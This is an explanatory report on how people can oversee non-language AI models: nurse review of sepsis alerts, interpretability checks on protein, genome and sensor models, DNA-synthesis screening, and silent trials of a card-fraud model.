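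Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item. An on-screen warning might meet the legal requirement without changing what a tired nurse does on a night shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The FAMOS results fit this criticism, since agreement rose only among readers who squeezed the reviews into a working day.

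The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the duty. The high-risk rules that impose it now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow device law alone, but they remain subject to the high-risk rules, apart from some low-risk devices whose makers certify them themselves, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A product already on the market by the 2028 date can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This could discourage developers from improving an old forecaster. The final duties for hospital software may also differ, because the Act's requirements can be limited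 where device law already has equivalent ones, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Neither law includes a measure of whether human review improves anything, but a hospital can measure this itself. For example, if nurses act on 120 of a month's 200 sepsis alerts and dismiss the other 80, blinded reviewers can later judge all 200 charts.

| | True alerts if review helps | True alerts if it doesn't |
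|---|---|---|
| 120 alerts the nurses acted on | 54 (45%) | 36 (30%) |
| 80 alerts the nurses dismissed | 6 (7.5%) | 24 (30%) |
| All 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |

In the first case, the nurses have information that the model lacks, perhaps from looking at the patient, and their review removes 74 false alarms but also dismisses 6 real cases. In the second, their judgments are no better than a coin toss, and the review removes correct warnings for 24 patients with sepsis. A hospital in the second case could comply with every item in Article 14 and would still do better to drop the review or give the nurses more time for it.

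## Proteins, genomes, payments and sensor data

Some results from health records depend on how hospitals work, and other non-language models operate under different conditions. A payment company learns about fraud when a customer complains, whereas nobody may ever check a model's prediction about a protein. Four questions help compare these cases.

| | Health records | Proteins and genomes | Payments | Industrial sensors |
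|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert look up a token? | Yes, in a code book | Yes, but one letter means little | Mostly | Yes, if the software keeps the units |
| How soon does the outcome arrive? | Hours to years | When someone runs an experiment, if ever | Days to months | Often seconds to days |
| Who records it? | Clinicians, who may have seen the forecast | Biologists, usually without the model | Cardholders and banks | Often the instrument that supplied the input |
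| Can one output do harm? | Yes, to one patient | Rarely, but possibly to very many people | Yes, usually a limited sum of money | Yes, if a machine acts on it |

### Proteins and an outside answer key

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 common kinds. Researchers call models trained on these strings protein language models, although the models do not read or write human language. A biologist can easily look up what each token means, such as L for leucine, but usually can't tell what a protein does by reading 300 of them.

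Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small protein model called ESM-2. They compared the resulting features with Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of known proteins, such as the sites where other molecules bind. ESM-2 learned from sequences alone, so the labels are information it never received. The comparison uses a score called F1:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

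Precision is the share of a feature's activity that falls inside the labelled region, and recall is the share of the region that the feature covers. One feature responds to only two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It made no false identifications in the test set, but the labelled region is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a region as found if the feature responds anywhere in it, which raises both figures to 1. This is reasonable but lenient, because a feature can be named after a whole region when it detects only a small part of it.

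By this measure, up to 2,548 of the roughly 10,000 features in a layer matched a label with an F1 above 0.5, and they covered up to 143 different labels. At most 46 individual neurons matched, covering at most 15 labels. When the team shuffled the model's weights, no features matched, though hundreds still each tracked a single amino acid.

Swiss-Prot can also show that a feature's name is too narrow. Three features matched the label for one family of barrel-shaped proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but the two with lower scores also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins. Nobody had such a reference for FlatASCEND's troponin feature, which could indicate a heart attack or severe illness in general. Descriptions of medical codes are a weaker check because the model takes the codes as input. Doctors' notes from the same visits would be a check more like Swiss-Prot, provided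 the model had not been trained on them.

Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features, so researchers need other ways to name the rest. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents have described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. These descriptions still need testing.

Even a correct match may reveal little about how a model works. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, which reads gene activity in single cells. About 52% of its active features matched at least one entry in five biological databases, but the features captured much less about how genes control one another. A model can group genes that work together without representing which one switches on the others.

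### A genome feature on unfamiliar bacteria

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and used a sparse autoencoder to look for known biology inside the model. They found features for the coding and non-coding parts of genes, which also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth, a species absent from the training data. Another feature responded to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

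The prophage feature was also active on fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence. It stayed active when the team scrambled those fragments, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised viral sequences. The result also suggests that the name "prophage" is incomplete, because the feature may respond partly to the layout of the bacterial store.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. So a feature name that looks right in a few well-studied genomes can be unreliable elsewhere, which is a good reason to test medical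 features at more than one hospital.

The reference data was also incomplete. The models in the study flagged 305 regions that it did not list as prophages. After a manual review, the team judged 22 of them likely to be viral and another 92 possibly viral. Some apparent false alarms were therefore probably correct, as can happen when a sepsis model flags a patient whose sepsis no clinician recognised.

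Researchers have begun to consider such features for biosecurity, where mislabeling a feature would matter more. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) looked for features that respond to genetic regions of concern. It treats the matches only as candidates, because the team chose the features and showed how they performed on the same data.

### Safeguards at either end of the model

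A low rate of serious errors may be acceptable for most uses of a hospital model, but a single design for a dangerous organism from a genome model could do great harm. The main safeguards for genome models therefore control what goes into the model and what people can make from its output.

Brixi and colleagues left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They then checked whether this had weakened the model as intended. One check was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next letter:

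> perplexity = 2^(average surprise in bits)

A model that gives each of the four DNA letters an equal chance has an average surprise of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. Its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses function, and its completions of such proteins were essentially random. These checks require known sequences and measurements, but no explanation from the model.

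Exclusion also makes the model of little use to people who study those viruses for good reasons. Developers decide once what to exclude, based on categories they have thought of in advance, and their decision doesn't address who uses the model afterwards.

Sequence screening comes later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, checks who the customer is, and refers suspicious orders to people who can investigate. The process is the same whether a model or a person designed the sequence. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) traces how screening in the United States moved from voluntary industry practice into government policy, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

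The White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Institutions with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify and red-team the screening software, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. The rule doesn't cover buyers without federal money, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers.

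Google DeepMind is developing SynthID Bio, a watermark for AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that does not degrade the protein's function. A supplier could use the watermark to learn where a design came from, but would still have to find out whether the protein was dangerous.

### Payments and disputed charges

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters that the payment company Ant International uses to detect card fraud. The model combines the histories of the user, card and device with details of the current payment and data on links between users. The whole decision must take less than 250 milliseconds, so nobody can review a payment before the system refuses it.

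An investigator could review a flagged payment afterwards, since its amount and time are easy to read. But the model receives the links between users as a list of numbers. In a test on past payments, the full model caught 10.1% of fraud when limited to flagging the riskiest 0.5% of payments, compared with 5.5% without the links. The results varied a good deal between runs, but an investigator who reads only one customer's payments probably lacks much of the information the model uses.

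The company learns about fraud when a cardholder tells the bank that a payment was not theirs and the bank takes the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Chargebacks take time, so recent payments look safer than they are. In the company's live test, a payment made on 3 August had 83 days to produce a chargeback before the records closed, but one made on 14 October had only 11. The delay affects every model in the test, so the comparison is still fair unless one model is better at stopping the kinds of fraud that customers report quickly.

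Refused payments are a harder problem because they can't produce a chargeback. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model refuses 5,000 payments, including 300 of the fraudulent ones. The records will later show the 700 frauds it missed, but they won't distinguish the 300 frauds it caught from the 4,700 honest payments it refused. If engineers retrain the model on payments that went through, the training data will lack the frauds that the earlier model was best at catching. A sepsis model has a similar problem if engineers retrain it on patients whom its alerts saved.

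Ant International dealt with this by starting with a silent trial. From 8 June to 2 August, it assigned payments at random to the new model or one of two older ones, which scored them without intervening. From 3 August, each model's scores decided which payments to refuse, with the same limit of 0.5%. The silent results allow a rough prediction of the live ones:

> expected fall in fraud = 1 − (share the new model misses ÷ share the old model misses)

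The oldest system, a set of decision trees, caught 7.39% of fraud in the silent trial and missed 92.61%. The new model missed 70.21%, a relative reduction of 24.2% in the miss rate.

| Model | Fraud caught in silent trial | Expected fall in fraud | Reported fall in chargebacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older neural network | 16.5% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| New model | 29.8% | 24.2% | 28.3% |

The expected figures are based on the number of payments and the reported ones on the amount of money, so they needn't match exactly, but they are close enough to suggest that the silent trial predicted live results well. The company reported all of these results itself, without a margin of error. Its headline figure, a 37.9% fall in losses, combines several payment businesses and is larger than the 28.3% fall for card payments on its main platform.

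Pretraining also helped this model when labels were scarce, as it did with health records. The company's Hong Kong business had only 732 confirmed cases. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained network caught 27.8% of fraud within the 0.5% limit, compared with 10.4% for the same network trained from scratch on all the labels. This comparison did not include decision trees, which were hard to beat on hospital data.

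Fraud differs from disease in that people are trying to defeat the model. Han and colleagues note that fraudsters continually adjust their tactics. They can see which payments succeed, so a model that stops one kind of fraud gives them a reason to try another. Some dataset shift in payments is therefore a response to the model, whereas most shift in hospitals is an unintended result of new codes, treatments or habits. Ten weeks of live results can't show how long the advantage will last.

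This also makes openness riskier for a fraud model than for a sepsis model, because criminals can exploit any weaknesses that are published. Ant International has withheld its model's detailed architecture and how it built its data sets, citing safety as well as competition, and says it plans to share more with outside advisers. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) reveals even less about results. It reports success at detecting abnormal behaviour only as a ratio to the existing system's score on an in-house measure. A ratio of 1.5 means 50% better on that measure, but outsiders can't tell from it how much fraud either system misses.

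### Sensors that check themselves

Engineers can quickly check the predictions of models that forecast readings from power grids or machinery. If a model predicts what a motor's temperature will be in ten minutes, an engineer has the real reading ten minutes later, without waiting for a diagnosis or a complaint. This makes it easy to track errors continuously and to notice many kinds of shift in the data.

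Comparing a forecast with the next reading can miss a sensor fault, because the same sensor often supplies both the input and the outcome. Suppose a motor is at 95°C but its sensor has drifted and reads 80°C. The model forecasts 80°C, the next reading is 80°C, and the recorded error is zero while the motor overheats. A second sensor would reveal the problem. The same token may also mean 40°C in one machine and 90°C in another if the software rescales each machine's readings by their usual level.

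Research on how these models work internally is recent. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the forecasting model Chronos-T5 and found no earlier use of the method on a foundation model for time series. Previous work mostly measured which inputs mattered, or changed the inputs to see how the output changed.

*TSAE* (2026) introduces an autoencoder for forecasting models and tests its features beyond reconstruction, covering purity, physical calibration and how sensitive the forecast is to changes in a feature. An engineer could test a feature named "evening peak" in a model of electricity demand in the same way. It should be active in the evening and not at other peaks, it should get stronger as demand rises, and switching it off should lower the evening forecast more than switching off a random feature does. Physical calibration is the most useful addition, because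 instruments measure demand in units that don't depend on what anyone names the feature. Some medical features could be tested similarly against a laboratory value, but no instrument measures "severe illness in general".

### Which difference matters most

Being able to look up a model's tokens explains very little about how easy the model is to oversee. DNA has the simplest vocabulary, but its strings are among the hardest to judge by eye. How soon outcomes appear explains more, because a fault can do damage for longer when they appear late. There are exceptions, though. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model whose published accuracy was misleading, even though sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days. Payment disputes can take months, but Ant International could still compare its models fairly clearly.

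The best explanation is who records the outcome, and whether they do so independently of the model. Cardholders don't see the fraud score before they complain, and the biologists who labelled proteins were not trying to explain ESM-2. In the sepsis studies, however, clinicians' orders were part of both the model's input and the definition of a case. When a sensor drifts, its later readings can also seem to confirm its earlier errors. Independence is never complete, since a refused payment can't lead to a dispute and a database of proteins has gaps. The type of data doesn't determine independence either. Ant International's results are clearer partly because it assigned payments at random.

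Whether such checks are enough depends on how much harm one output could do. A payment company can let a few suspicious payments through to see whether its model was right about them. A hospital can withhold alerts for this purpose only for cases near the alert threshold. Nobody can run that experiment with a dangerous virus, so oversight of genome models has to rely more on exclusion and screening, which happen before there is any outcome to record.
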